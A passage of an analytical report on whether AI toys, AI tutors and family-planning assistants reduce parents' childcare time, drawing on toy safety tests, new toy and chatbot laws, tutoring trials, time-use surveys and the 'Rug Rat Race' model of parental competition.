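| Ropet Kamomo | Listened whenever it was on, and took unexpected photos even in a mode meant to prevent them |

The filters on the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on. A parent who listens to the first five minutes and then goes to make dinner has heard only the part of the conversation least likely to go wrong.

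Common Sense Media (2026) found similar failures in a January 2026 assessment. It judged 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable for children, although every toy it tested had some protection around sensitive topics. Testers look for weak points, so the share in ordinary play is probably much lower. But a child can also cause a failure with an innocent question. When the BBC asked a teddy marketed for children as young as three how babies are made, the toy apparently misheard and replied, "I can't help with killing you." Stan (2026) reports in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* that nobody could find out who made the toy.

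Kumma's improvement shows that a company can fix a bad filter within a year. Alilo also said it was reviewing its bunny after the 2025 tests, but the bunny failed again. Miko says its robot does better than leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests, and that PIRG's report named its safeguards the most consistent. Parents have some reason to prefer one toy to another, but most will not have read the test results, and a software update could change how a toy behaves.

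Research with children is at an early stage. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes workshops where young children set up an AI character, tested it, and tried to repair it when it did not behave as they wanted. Researchers studied the children's settings and conversations, and some children returned to the same features in later sessions. The character was not in a physical toy, and the sessions were too short to show what happens after weeks of use, when the novelty may have worn off or the child may have grown attached. The study was not designed to measure adults' time, but a child at home who can't repair a character will probably call a parent.

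### What the toy might replace

A curious 4-year-old can ask more questions than a parent can answer while cooking. A toy that answered them well would give the child some conversation and the parent a quieter half hour. According to The National (2025), PIRG itself accepts that chatbots could give children personalized help with learning, alongside parents and teachers, and refers to research in which chatbots improved children's language skills. In PBS News's *Helpful or harmful?* (2026), the researcher Lauren Girouard says that children can learn information from technology by preschool age. Children who would otherwise hear little conversation might benefit most, as they seem to have from early television. If so, unsafe answers are a reason to build better filters. Reason Foundation's testimony against the bill, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*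 (2026), argues that the ban would deny children potentially beneficial technology.

Many critics think better filters would not be enough. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay argues that the toys displace human interaction and play that uses all the senses, according to Michigan Public (2025). Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the rule for a good toy as "90% kid and 10% toy." An AI bear supplies half of a conversation that a child with a silent bear would have to invent entirely. A chatbot that always seems patient and interested may also give a child less practice in waiting, sharing attention and making up after a quarrel. Common Sense Media says young children cannot reliably tell AI from a real person.

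Both sides could be right about different homes. Like television, an AI toy frees much of a parent's time only if it replaces time the child would have spent with the parent. It would therefore save parents the most time in the homes where the critics' objection is strongest.

Some parents would rather use AI in a way that saves them no time. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) reports interviews with ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15. One idea that emerged was a family game in which AI helps a parent and child play together. Such a game wouldn't replace the parent, but the parent would have to be there.

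### The work that comes with the toy

Choosing a toy takes research. Many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as 3 while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. A careful parent would also have to ask which company's model the toy uses and where the recordings go. PIRG's R.J. Cross warns that a toy may pick up any conversation near it and send it to the manufacturer and probably to the company that supplies the AI.

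The parent then has to set the controls and, judging from the Ropet toy's unexpected photos, check that they work. If a child and a toy together speak 100 words a minute, an hour of play produces a 6,000-word transcript, which takes an adult 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Alerts are quicker to read, but they can miss things, and false alerts would cause some of the same trouble as baby monitors.

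Pediatricians at Lurie Children's recommend using AI together with the child, setting limits on time and activities, and holding regular family check-ins. They also want parents to tell the child which conversations to report. The advice is sensible, but nearly all of it takes parents' time, and they have to revise the rules as the child grows.

A toy that depends on a company's servers can also stop working when the company fails. Moxie was a $799 robot companion for children aged 5 to 10, made by the California company Embodied. In December 2024, Embodied announced that a funding round had collapsed and that it was closing. The robots would soon lose the ability to talk, and the company could not promise refunds. It gave parents a letter to help explain the news to their children. Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a home computer, if someone in the family could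 install it.

Unlike a washing machine, an AI companion can stop working when its manufacturer goes out of business, and parents may then have to console their child. Moxie's owners had to do both emotional and technical work that they could not have planned for. Subscriptions can create similar work on a smaller scale. Alilo charges $4.99 a month for its bunny's chatbot, and Common Sense Media found companions that limit free use to 30 hours a month. A parent who wants to stop paying may first have to persuade a child who thinks of the toy as a friend.

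### Whom the rules bind

The newest American laws place almost all their duties on companies. California's Senate Bill 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot, which it defines as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) covers only physical products for play by children under 16, which leaves out apps. It also exempts voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship. The ban therefore does not cover the chatbots and speakers that children in the Lurie Children's survey used most.

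Another California law, signed the same day in September 2026, covers chatbots more broadly. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law requires time limits for minors and makes operators alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The table shows how these duties could still leave parents with work to do.

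| Rule | What companies must do | What may fall to parents |
|---|---|---|
| California toy ban, January 2027 to January 2031 | Stop making and selling AI companion toys for children under 16 | Deciding whether to keep a toy they already own |
| New York toy ban, five years from February 22, 2027 | Stop making, distributing and selling certain AI chatbot toys for children 12 and under | The same |
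| California chatbot law, signed in 2026 | Limit minors' time, provide mental health resources and alert parents to threats of self-harm | Responding to an alert |
| California chatbot law, passed in 2025 | Tell users known to be minors that they are talking to AI | Making sure the child doesn't use an adult's account |
| Amazon's policy, December 2026 | Get approval before selling AI toys, and meet extra safety and privacy requirements | Checking toys bought earlier or elsewhere |

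California's toy ban does not penalize a parent for owning a banned toy or letting a child use it. But it says "no person" may sell one, so a parent who resold a used AI bear might break the law. Federal privacy law also places the legal duty on companies, which must get a parent's consent before they collect personal data online from a child under 13. The parent still has to read the request and decide.

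After more than 150 organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling the toys, Amazon changed its policy and removed products from Miko, Curio, Alilo and several other brands. Fairplay told Giella that Amazon had missed a few. eBay had not done the same as Amazon by early December. Walmart says it blocks AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements. In Britain, 52 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords want AI toys taken off sale until they are shown to be safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*).

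Bans and approval schemes could save parents more work than adding more settings would, because one competent test can replace thousands of families' separate attempts to judge a toy. They could also leave some families in the same position as Moxie's owners, because a small company that can no longer sell through its largest retailer or in two large states may not be able to keep its servers running for the toys it has already sold.

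### The effect on childcare hours

None of these surveys, tests and workshops measured how long parents spent on care with and without an AI toy. They also don't show how often the toys give unsafe answers in ordinary family play, or whether children interrupt their parents less. Any estimate of the time saved is therefore rough.

Suppose a 4-year-old starts using an AI toy for an hour a day, which would use up about 30 free hours a month. Before, a parent spent 15 minutes of that hour playing with the child and 45 minutes cooking while the child played nearby. The table shows how the parent would spend the hour under different ways of using the toy.

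| | Primary childcare | Secondary childcare | Checking after bedtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toy | 15 | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| Parent cooks, then reads alerts | 0 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Parent cooks, then reads the full transcript | 0 | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Parent sits and listens to the toy | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In this hypothetical example, the parent who relies on alerts gets 15 more minutes to cook but remains responsible for the child for the whole hour. The parent who sits and listens does much more active care than before, if a time diary counts listening as active care, as it does watching a child swim. Adults living with a child under 6 average 34 minutes a day of play as a main activity, and a toy is unlikely to replace more than part of that.

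For a child under 6, a toy that the family uses often might cut primary childcare by 5 to 15 minutes a day, but a cautious parent could spend all of that time on checking. Secondary childcare would probably stay the same or rise by the few minutes that parent and child used to spend playing together. School-age children play with their parents less, so the saving in primary childcare would be smaller.

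Better filters would reduce how much adults need to check what AI toys say, but young children would still need an adult at home. Much of their supervision is about physical danger, and a toy can't physically step in when, for example, a toddler falls off a chair.

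## Do AI tutors take over parents' help with schoolwork?

Older children need less protection from physical danger than toddlers do, and more of the care they get at home concerns school. Even so, the average American mother whose youngest child is between 6 and 12 spends just under two hours a week on school-related care, and the average father spends about 20 minutes. An AI tutor that did all of it could save them at most that much time. Chinese parents could save more. *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that parents' weekly tutoring time for primary-school children rose from 3.7 to 5.9 hours.

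### The parts of homework help

A parent who helps with homework does several jobs at once, and an AI tutor is much better at some of them than at others.

| Part of the work | What a parent does | What an AI tutor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the child started | Calls the child to the table, puts the phone away and decides what comes first | Suggest an order and send reminders, which the child can ignore |
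| Explaining | Finds another way to put something the child doesn't understand | Most of it |
| Checking | Goes through the answers | Most of it, if the tutor has the school's requirements |
| Keeping up morale | Calms a frustrated child and tries to stay calm too | Reply patiently every time, though an upset child may want a parent |
| Dealing with the school | Reads messages, signs forms and talks to teachers | Draft a message, once the parent has decided what to ask |

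Parents may stay involved in schoolwork more to keep children working than to explain or check the work. In Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), *Learning Together*, a mother said that she and other parents rarely discussed how to solve a particular problem, because anything to do with the schoolwork itself usually had a solution. They talked about children who were distracted or slow. "What is hard to resolve are the human factors," she said. In her home, an AI tutor that explained fractions perfectly would save a few minutes, but someone would still have to get the child to return to the work.

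### What Chinese parents said

Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 mothers and 6 fathers of children in grades 1 to 3. All 18 parents already used AI products, such as apps that solve a problem from a photograph. The mother mainly supervised homework in ten homes, the father in three, and both parents in five.

AI saved these parents effort mainly in explaining and checking schoolwork. One mother bought a learning device because her child could follow its video explanations, and she felt much less stressed. Another used a pen that reads English words aloud because she was not always sure how to pronounce them. A father liked being able to scan a page and see all the answers. When one mother was too tired to write a model composition, she had an app generate one, edited it and gave it to her child to copy. Copying it probably taught the child little about planning an essay.

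The same tools also created work for parents. Some gave generic answers that did not match what the school wanted, so parents had to correct them, which the researchers call "debugging." One mother found it hard to get the device back from her child when she was exhausted. Another said her child mostly used the chatbot Doubao for jokes and company, and after three months she judged it worse for learning than an ordinary learning device. Some parents wanted a tool that would take over completely. "Because once it takes over, I can go do my own thing," one father said of the product he hoped for. That wish suggests that the several AI tools these parents already owned did not do the whole job.

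In several families the father helped with mathematics and the mother with Chinese and English. Who helped also depended on the parents' jobs, and one husband worked away from home for three or four months at a time. Several mothers and two fathers described fathers as impatient, and one mother said her husband's shouting made their child cry. A child who could not follow one parent's explanation often got help from the other. If a father's share is explaining hard mathematics problems, an AI tutor could take over most of it but little of the mother's share, which includes planning and soothing.

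Li and colleagues first interviewed 12 adults from seven families with children in elementary or junior high school. More than one adult helped with schoolwork in five of the families, and the helpers were mostly parents and grandmothers. Most of the grandmothers in the study had less schooling than the parents, so they reminded the child to work and checked only that the homework was finished. Whoever was free answered questions from children in the lowest grades. The adults rarely told each other what they had covered, and one person often did most of the work.

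All 12 adults worried that children would copy answers from AI, and many of them restricted or banned its use without an adult. They had found three ways to use it themselves:

- Some talked through a composition with the child first, and let the child use AI only to add detail once the structure was clear. This keeps the parent at the table.
- Some asked AI how to solve a problem, learned the method and then taught it to the child. This helps a parent who has forgotten the material, but the parent still gives the lesson.
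- Some had AI check finished homework, which saved them from working every problem again.

Only the last of these clearly saves time, and it affects the part of the work that a grandmother can least easily take over.

Li and colleagues then built a program that divides a week's learning tasks among the adults in a family and advises them on how to teach. Eleven families tried it for at least a week and completed 160 small tasks. Some parents said it spared them from deciding what to teach each day, and one mother said her husband felt more responsible once he had tasks of his own. But families also used it to add lessons in peeling fruit, the background of classical poems and warming up for basketball. One father said it encouraged parents to take tutoring more seriously. The families seem to have raised their standards, and some of the work seems to have moved from mothers to fathers. The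 test had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the families' total hours rose or fell.

Both studies are small and cover families who had already chosen to use AI. They are better evidence of which parts of the work AI affects than of how much time it saves.

### What the tutoring trials found

Parents can hand over the explaining only if children learn from the tutor. A trial in Turkey showed how this can go wrong. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practicing mathematics among nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students were in grades 9 to 11 in about fifty classrooms, and the trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023. One group practiced with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. According to Knowledge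 at Wharton, a second group used a version designed with input from teachers that gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only textbooks and notes.

During practice, the plain chatbot raised students' grades by 48% and the version with hints by 127%. When the researchers then tested everyone without the chatbots, students who had used the plain one scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. Students who had been given hints did about as well as the textbook group, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the plain chatbot as a crutch.

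Later trials, mostly with newer models, have gone better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi at five British secondary schools, in which a Google model trained for teaching drafted questions and human tutors worked with them. Google's team also ran a larger trial in Sierra Leone, where 48 classrooms either used AI in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks or carried on as usual. Contractor and Reyes (2026) summarize that trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* and report their own, in which American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school.

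| Trial | People | AI compared with | Result on work done without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000, across all groups | Textbooks and notes | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | Same trial | Textbooks and notes | About the same |
| Google and Eedi, Britain | 165 | Human tutors alone | 66.2% solved new problems, against 60.7% |
| Google, Sierra Leone | 1,763 | Usual lessons | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
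| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | The same assignment without AI | 0.28 standard deviations higher at once, 0.21 a week later |
| *StudentBench* | 2,383 | Expert human tutors | Equivalent gains |

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student in the middle of a class of 100 up seven or eight places. Structured programs with human tutors average 0.29. AI and human tutors differ mainly in price. In *StudentBench*, one AI tutor cost about half a cent for each percentage point a learner gained, while the human tutors cost $4.81. A family that pays for tutoring could therefore save a lot of money by switching to AI, but the parents wouldn't necessarily spend fewer unpaid hours helping with schoolwork.

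These trials recorded students' scores and sometimes how students spent their time, but none measured parents' hours or followed young children doing homework at home. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) notes that even in schools, there is still little evidence on AI built for a particular science curriculum and used under ordinary conditions. In the trials, a teacher, a researcher or the study schedule got students to sit down and start, which is the parent's job at home.

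### Why a tutor that gives answers away needs watching

In the Turkish study, parents of the students with the plain chatbot would have seen far more correct practice problems, even though the students were learning less. Correct homework used to be fair evidence that a child understood the material, and a parent could check it in a few minutes. When a chatbot gives answers away, a parent who wants to know whether the child is learning has to watch how the child works, which takes much longer.

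Children who finish their homework quickly with AI free up their parents' evening, but they may be the ones who most need checking. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which Chinese secondary students who used AI did worse on exams. The loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well. In a FutureEd *From the Field* article on the June 2026 paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a researcher named Rismanchian said the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

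Better design reduces the problem. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners to do more of the thinking themselves, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. But a child at home can close a tutor designed this way and open an ordinary chatbot. In Contractor and Reyes's own trial, 36% of the students who used AI had it do at least some of the work for them, although they knew they would be tested later and that their performance affected their pay. An eight-year-old with no such reward will probably show less restraint.

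A parent can check in less time by testing the child without the tutor, as the trials did. Some of the parents Li and colleagues interviewed already had AI write problems similar to the homework and asked the child to solve them. If a child works with a tutor for an hour on five evenings a week, a parent who sits beside the child spends five hours. Giving the child three similar problems each evening, without the tutor, might take the parent ten minutes a time, or 50 minutes a week. This works well for arithmetic and less well for essays, and it doesn't help a child who hasn't started.

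Parents who only want the homework finished can skip the checking and keep all the time an AI tutor saves them. They may lose some of that time later if the child falls behind and needs more help before an exam.

### Why childcare time rose after the mid-1990s

Even with a reliable tutor, parents would still have to decide how much homework help to give, and some judge the right amount by how much other families do. One father told Wang and colleagues that his wife talked with other mothers about how many practice papers their children could finish in a day, then came home and asked him to give their child more.

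Ramey and Ramey (2010), in *The Rug Rat Race*, argue that this kind of rivalry changed how American parents spend their time. They linked 13 time-diary surveys from 1965 to 2008 and found that childcare time fell or stayed flat for decades, rose sharply from the mid-1990s and leveled off in the early 2000s. Mothers without a four-year college degree added over 4 hours of childcare a week, and mothers with one added over 9. Fathers' hours also rose, but by less. Among college-educated mothers, the extra time came from leisure, sleep and personal care, which together took up 10 fewer hours a week in 2008 than in 1975. One survey from just before the rise probably undercounted childcare, so the rise may look somewhat steeper than it was.

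Ramey and Ramey first tested several other explanations for the increase in childcare time. Family incomes rose by about a third between 1975 and 2008, but richer parents spend only slightly more time on childcare, so this would account for about 0.6 hours a week at most. Fear of crime does not fit the timing, because violent crime peaked in 1991 and then fell as childcare time rose.

Their own explanation starts with a rise in applicants, as the number of students finishing high school climbed after a low around 1990. Between 1990 and 2005, college enrollment by recent high school graduates grew by 30%, but first-year enrollment grew by less than 13% at ten elite universities and by 10% at the top 25 liberal arts colleges. If colleges take the best-prepared applicants first, and parents' time improves preparation, each family has to spend more of it to win the same place.

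In their model, a parent who spends h hours preparing a child for a college of quality q gains qh and bears a cost d(h), which rises faster with each extra hour. With plenty of places, the parent stops when one more hour costs as much as it brings. When there are too few places at the top colleges for all the children of college-educated parents, the hours needed for a top place rise until those parents no longer care which kind of college their child attends:

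q₁h₁ − d(h₁) = q₂h₂ − d(h₂)

Here q₁ and h₁ are the quality of a top college and the hours needed to get in, and q₂ and h₂ are the same for a second-tier college. Suppose q₁ is 10, q₂ is 8 and the burden of h hours is h²/2. If there are enough places at top colleges, a parent would choose 10 hours a week. If there are too few, the requirement rises to 16. A family that puts in 16 hours and wins a top place is then no better off than one that puts in 8 and gets a second-tier place, because the extra effort cancels out the advantage of the better college.

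### Canada, and the critics

Ramey and Ramey used Canada to test whether rivalry for places at prestigious universities drove the American increase. Just over 60% of high school graduates went on to further study in both countries, but Canada's public universities were formally equal, most students stayed in their home province, and sports and clubs did not count for admission. If this rivalry was the cause, college-educated Canadians should have seen little increase.

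| Change in weekly hours of care, mid-1980s to 2000s | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| College-educated mothers | Almost 9 | 1 |
| College-educated fathers | 6 | 2 |
| Less educated mothers | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Less educated fathers | About 3 | About 3 |

The contrast among college-educated parents is striking, although the Canadian figures also include care of adults. In a comment published with *The Rug Rat Race*, the economists Daniel Sacks and Betsey Stevenson pointed out that college-educated Canadian mothers had started out spending over 7 more hours a week on care than other Canadian mothers, while the American gap had been less than an hour. Rivalry for American colleges cannot explain why the Canadian gap was initially so large, or why it shrank.

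Sacks and Stevenson also estimated how much of the increase in childcare time competition for college could explain. Ramey and Ramey had found that college-educated mothers spend more time on childcare in states where this competition is stiffer. Sacks and Stevenson applied that relationship to the national rise in competition from 1992 to 2004, and it predicted an increase of only about half an hour a week. They thought many parents were investing in their children's skills or simply enjoying their company. Play accounted for about a quarter of the actual increase.

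The economist Erik Hurst objected that the extra hours were concentrated in homes with young children rather than teenagers. In diaries from 2003 to 2005, among mothers whose youngest child was under 5, those with a college education spent 9.4 hours a week more on childcare than the others. When the youngest was a teenager, the difference was one hour. Ramey and Ramey replied that a home with a toddler may also contain older children, and that in the surveys up to 2000, which recorded care of younger and older children separately, care of young children was not driving the increase. Hurst also compared states and found that the gap between more and less educated mothers grew least where families had no highly ranked state university to fall back on, although Ramey and Ramey's explanation implied it should have grown most there. He suspected that the cause was widening differences in income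 or in the rewards for skill.

Rivalry probably explains some of the increase, but the critics' evidence suggests well under half. It could still matter for AI tutors, because they could save parents so little time. If rivalry led the average mother to add even half an hour a week, that would cancel about a quarter of the two hours she could save if a tutor did everything.

### When every child has a tutor

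Suppose three children compete for two places, and their parents' help gives them the equivalent of 16, 12 and 8 hours of preparation a week. Each family then gets an AI tutor that adds the equivalent of 5 hours, bringing the totals to 21, 17 and 13. The same two children win, but they now need 5 more hours of preparation to stay ahead of the third. If the second child's parent responds to the tutor by cutting back from 12 hours to 7, that child's total falls to 12 and the third child gets the place. All three children may have learned more, but no parent can safely do less unless the others do too.

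In Ramey and Ramey's model, effort could even rise. The table extends the example above, with the same cost of parents' time.

| Situation | q₁ | q₂ | Weekly hours needed for a top place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough places at top colleges | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Too few places | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Too few places, and AI makes each hour of a parent's help 25% more effective | 12.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Too few places, but top colleges are only slightly better | 8.2 | 8 | 10 |

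The third row describes AI that makes a parent a better teacher, like the program that Li and colleagues tested. If AI instead taught so well that a parent's help added nothing, parents would stop tutoring. They might then compete in other ways. Among American families whose youngest child was 5 or older, college-educated mothers spent more time driving children around than on any other kind of childcare, and an AI tutor cannot do that driving. If AI gave most applicants good grades, colleges might also put more weight on extracurricular activities such as soccer.

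The last row shows what could happen if AI lowered the returns to elite schooling, for example because employers began to test applicants' skills and cared less about where they had studied. Parents' hours fall from 16 to 10 in the example, though even a 2.5% advantage for the top colleges keeps them above the 8 hours that a second-tier place takes. AI could also increase that advantage, and parents' hours with it, if it left fewer well-paid jobs and employers gave those to graduates of famous universities.

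Parents may respond slowly to either change. The extra pay that American college graduates earn grew more slowly after 1990 than in the 1980s, yet childcare time jumped in the mid-1990s. This suggests that parents were not adjusting their childcare time to the average graduate's pay, although the pay figure covers all colleges and is weak evidence about elite ones. If Sacks and Stevenson are right that much of the extra time is enjoyable, parents would keep spending those hours with their children even if elite colleges lost their advantage.

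Ramey and Ramey suggest two remedies that do not depend on technology. Sought-after colleges could admit more students or give more weight to qualities that parents cannot directly influence. In their model, either change would reduce the hours parents spend competing for places.

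## Do AI assistants lighten the work of planning family life?

Before a parent can drive a child to soccer practice, someone has to notice that registration closes on Friday, choose a league, order shin guards and work out who is free on Tuesdays. This is cognitive labor, and companies sell AI family assistants to take it over. Planning ought to be one of the easier parts of family care to automate, because software can read a league's emails but can't do physical work such as bathing a toddler.

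### One soccer season, stage by stage

Cognitive labor runs from anticipating a need to monitoring the result, and Daminger explains in Behavioral Scientist that these stages burden people differently. Couples often make decisions by talking, and they can postpone an important one until a convenient time. Anticipating happens mostly in one person's head, is hard to schedule, and can easily interrupt paid work or an evening off. An assistant that took over the anticipating might therefore bring more relief than one that helped with decisions, even if it saved less time.

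| Stage | What a parent does for a soccer season | What an assistant can do | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | Remembers in July that fall registration is about to close | Send reminders based on emails and last year's calendar | The child has outgrown her cleats, or has gone off soccer |
| Finding options | Compares leagues and looks for a carpool | Compare prices, times and distances, and draft messages | What other parents say about the coach |
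| Deciding | Weighs Saturday games against visits to grandparents | Set out the costs and the clashes | How much the family cares about each |
| Monitoring | Follows schedule changes and sees whether the child is happy | Update the calendar and warn of conflicts | The child is unusually quiet after practice |

An ordinary chatbot helps parents most with finding options, because they have to notice a need before they can ask about it. A mother writing for Partnership on AI has Siri remind her to sign up for swim lessons, but she has to think of the lessons first. The Persistent's *Alexa, How Do I Stop This Meltdown?* is by a researcher who studies unpaid family work and still forgot to arrange her son's 18-month appointment. Her phone could have reminded her if she had asked it to.

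Slaughter and Patel Thompson (2024) also use a soccer season to show how much an assistant would have to do. The visible part is turning the league's email into calendar entries and redoing them when the schedule changes a week later. The assistant would also have to look up field locations, note jersey colors, sign up for snack duty and set the right reminders. If one parent couldn't make a game, it would have to alert the other, and if neither could, find them a time to talk about it. Slaughter and Patel Thompson call this an "iceberg" problem and warn that an assistant that handles only the visible work would do little to lighten a parent's load.

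Much of the information an assistant needs to plan family life is in parents' heads. General chatbots learn mostly from public data, which doesn't include details such as one grandfather's refusal to drive after dark. A parent can type these in, but remembering which ones matter and keeping them up to date adds to the planning work.

Patel Thompson has a commercial interest in the idea because she leads Milo, an OpenAI-backed family assistant company, according to Ipsos' *How AI can (maybe?) make parenting roles more equal*. Early products covered only part of what she and Slaughter describe. TIME reported that Milo could scan a birthday invitation, add the party to the calendar, warn of conflicts and put a present on the to-do list. A rival, Ohai, used human staff for harder jobs such as booking appointments by phone.

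### What parents report

In Lurie Children's survey of parents, 81% had used AI to help with parenting tasks, and two in three said it had reduced their mental load. Parents said it saved them an average of 58 minutes a week. The most common uses were health or medical information (53%), meal planning or grocery lists (49%), behavior advice (43%), homework or academic support (42%) and planning activities or crafts (37%). In most of these uses, the parent has already noticed a need and wants options for meeting it.

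The table compares the 58 minutes with the time adults recorded in the 2025 American Time Use Survey. The last two rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in primary activities for the civilian population* and cover employed adults with a child under 18 at home.

| Activity | Minutes a week | 58 minutes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Primary childcare, child under 6 at home | 966 | 6% |
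| Primary childcare, youngest child 6 to 17 | 329 | 18% |
| Household management | 46 | 126% |
| Household management, food preparation and cleanup, and shopping for goods | 479 | 12% |

The comparison with childcare is rough because the reported time savings include meals and errands, which the diaries count as housework or shopping. Parents also estimated the savings themselves, and nobody timed the same tasks with and without AI.

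Parents could not have saved more time on household management than they spent on it, so part of the 58 minutes in the third row must come from other work. Some may also be planning that parents do in their heads and the diaries don't record, which would help explain why so many parents report a lighter mental load.

Some parents probably also overestimate the savings. Among those who had used AI for parenting, 43% used it weekly and 15% every day. If these are separate groups, just under half of all parents use it at least once a week. Assuming the other parents save almost nothing, these regular users would each have to save about two hours a week for the average across all parents to reach 58 minutes. A parent who plans every meal with a chatbot could save that much, but one who asks a single question about a rash probably wouldn't. Lurie Children's doesn't say how it recruited the parents.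 If it found them online, the sample may include too many AI users.

It is also unclear whether parents subtracted the time they spent checking the advice. Half said they always double-check AI parenting advice before following it, and another 41% said they sometimes do. If a chatbot saves ten minutes of searching and the parent spends six confirming the answer, the saving is four minutes. Parents who skip the check save the full ten minutes but risk acting on bad advice. Health is the most common use and also one of the subjects on which parents trust AI least.

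Using AI for parenting help can create new worries. A third of parents in the survey thought other parents would judge them for it, and 16% felt guilty about it. *Why AI Agents Won't Fix Motherhood* (Jones, 2026) reports that an article about how the former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer uses AI in parenting caused an uproar online.

### What browsing records add

Browsing records don't rely on parents' guesses. Blank and colleagues studied home computers and used the sites each household visited in 2021 to predict whether it would adopt ChatGPT. They scored each website by how many of its five main activities ChatGPT could do or help with. Facebook scored zero, while Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored five. A household's exposure was the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites scoring four or five. Blank and colleagues then compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 for 42,886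 households, matching those of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area.

Households one standard deviation higher in exposure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing grew about 4% more than other households' did, but their productive browsing grew no faster. If ChatGPT caused the whole difference, the few extra households that adopted it must account for all of it, and their leisure browsing would have risen to about 4.5 times its previous level.

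That estimate is very imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 11% more leisure browsing to 18 times as much. The finding that time on productive sites did not change is just as uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than 60% to a near tripling. The shift in the mix of browsing toward leisure is better established, with the productive share falling by 21 percentage points.

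The differences between households are so small that any other link between their 2021 habits and their later leisure would badly distort the results. For example, students who used study sites heavily in 2021 might have spent more time on games three years later anyway. But Blank and colleagues found no significant difference in trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, and most of the change came in 2024, when more people were using it, so ChatGPT probably shifted some households' browsing toward leisure.

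To estimate how much faster ChatGPT made productive tasks, Blank and colleagues first worked out what households do with extra time online. They used rainfall, which keeps people indoors. When total browsing rose by 1% because of rain, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%, or 0.68 times as much. They then counted any shortfall from this ratio among ChatGPT adopters as efficiency:

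efficiency gain = e^(0.68 × L − P) − 1

L is the change in leisure browsing among adopters and P is the change in productive browsing, both in logarithms. The paper's estimates are 1.512 for L and 0.011 for P, which imply a gain of about 176% if ChatGPT did nothing to improve leisure. If it improved leisure somewhat, the gain falls to 76%, the bottom of the paper's preferred range. Under assumptions described in the paper as possible but less likely, the gain is about 1%.

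Blank and colleagues scale these percentages by a factor that reflects how quickly extra productive browsing loses its value to a household, so they are not simple increases in speed. Without the scaling, every set of assumptions they consider implies that ChatGPT made productive tasks more than 20 times as fast. That might be true of finding out how to fix a faucet, but it is hard to believe as an average. The estimated increase in leisure is probably too large, and the study is better evidence that ChatGPT saves time on online tasks than of how much time it saves.

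Few of those tasks seem to involve planning family life. In the half hours when households used ChatGPT, 80% of their browsing time went to productive sites, a category that includes education, childcare and shopping. But of the 30 sites that stood out most compared with the browsing of people who never used ChatGPT, about half were for courses, textbooks or studying. The records also don't show who was using the computer. If a teenager finishes an essay early and plays a game, the household appears to have gained leisure, even if a parent spent the whole evening cooking and packing lunches.

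The study also shows which households adopted ChatGPT first.

| Share of households that had used ChatGPT | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Youngest | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Oldest | 6.3% | 10.6% |

The gap in ChatGPT use between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, which Blank and colleagues describe as a widening divide. But the relative gap narrowed, with high-income households going from 1.7 times as likely as low-income households to have used ChatGPT to 1.5 times. The records leave out phones, so they may miss more of the AI use in households that have a phone but rarely use a computer.

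The study's data leave out everything people do offline, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT reduced the hours parents spend on care. The data also end in December 2024, so they offer little evidence about newer assistants that act on their own.

### Would easier planning lead families to do more?

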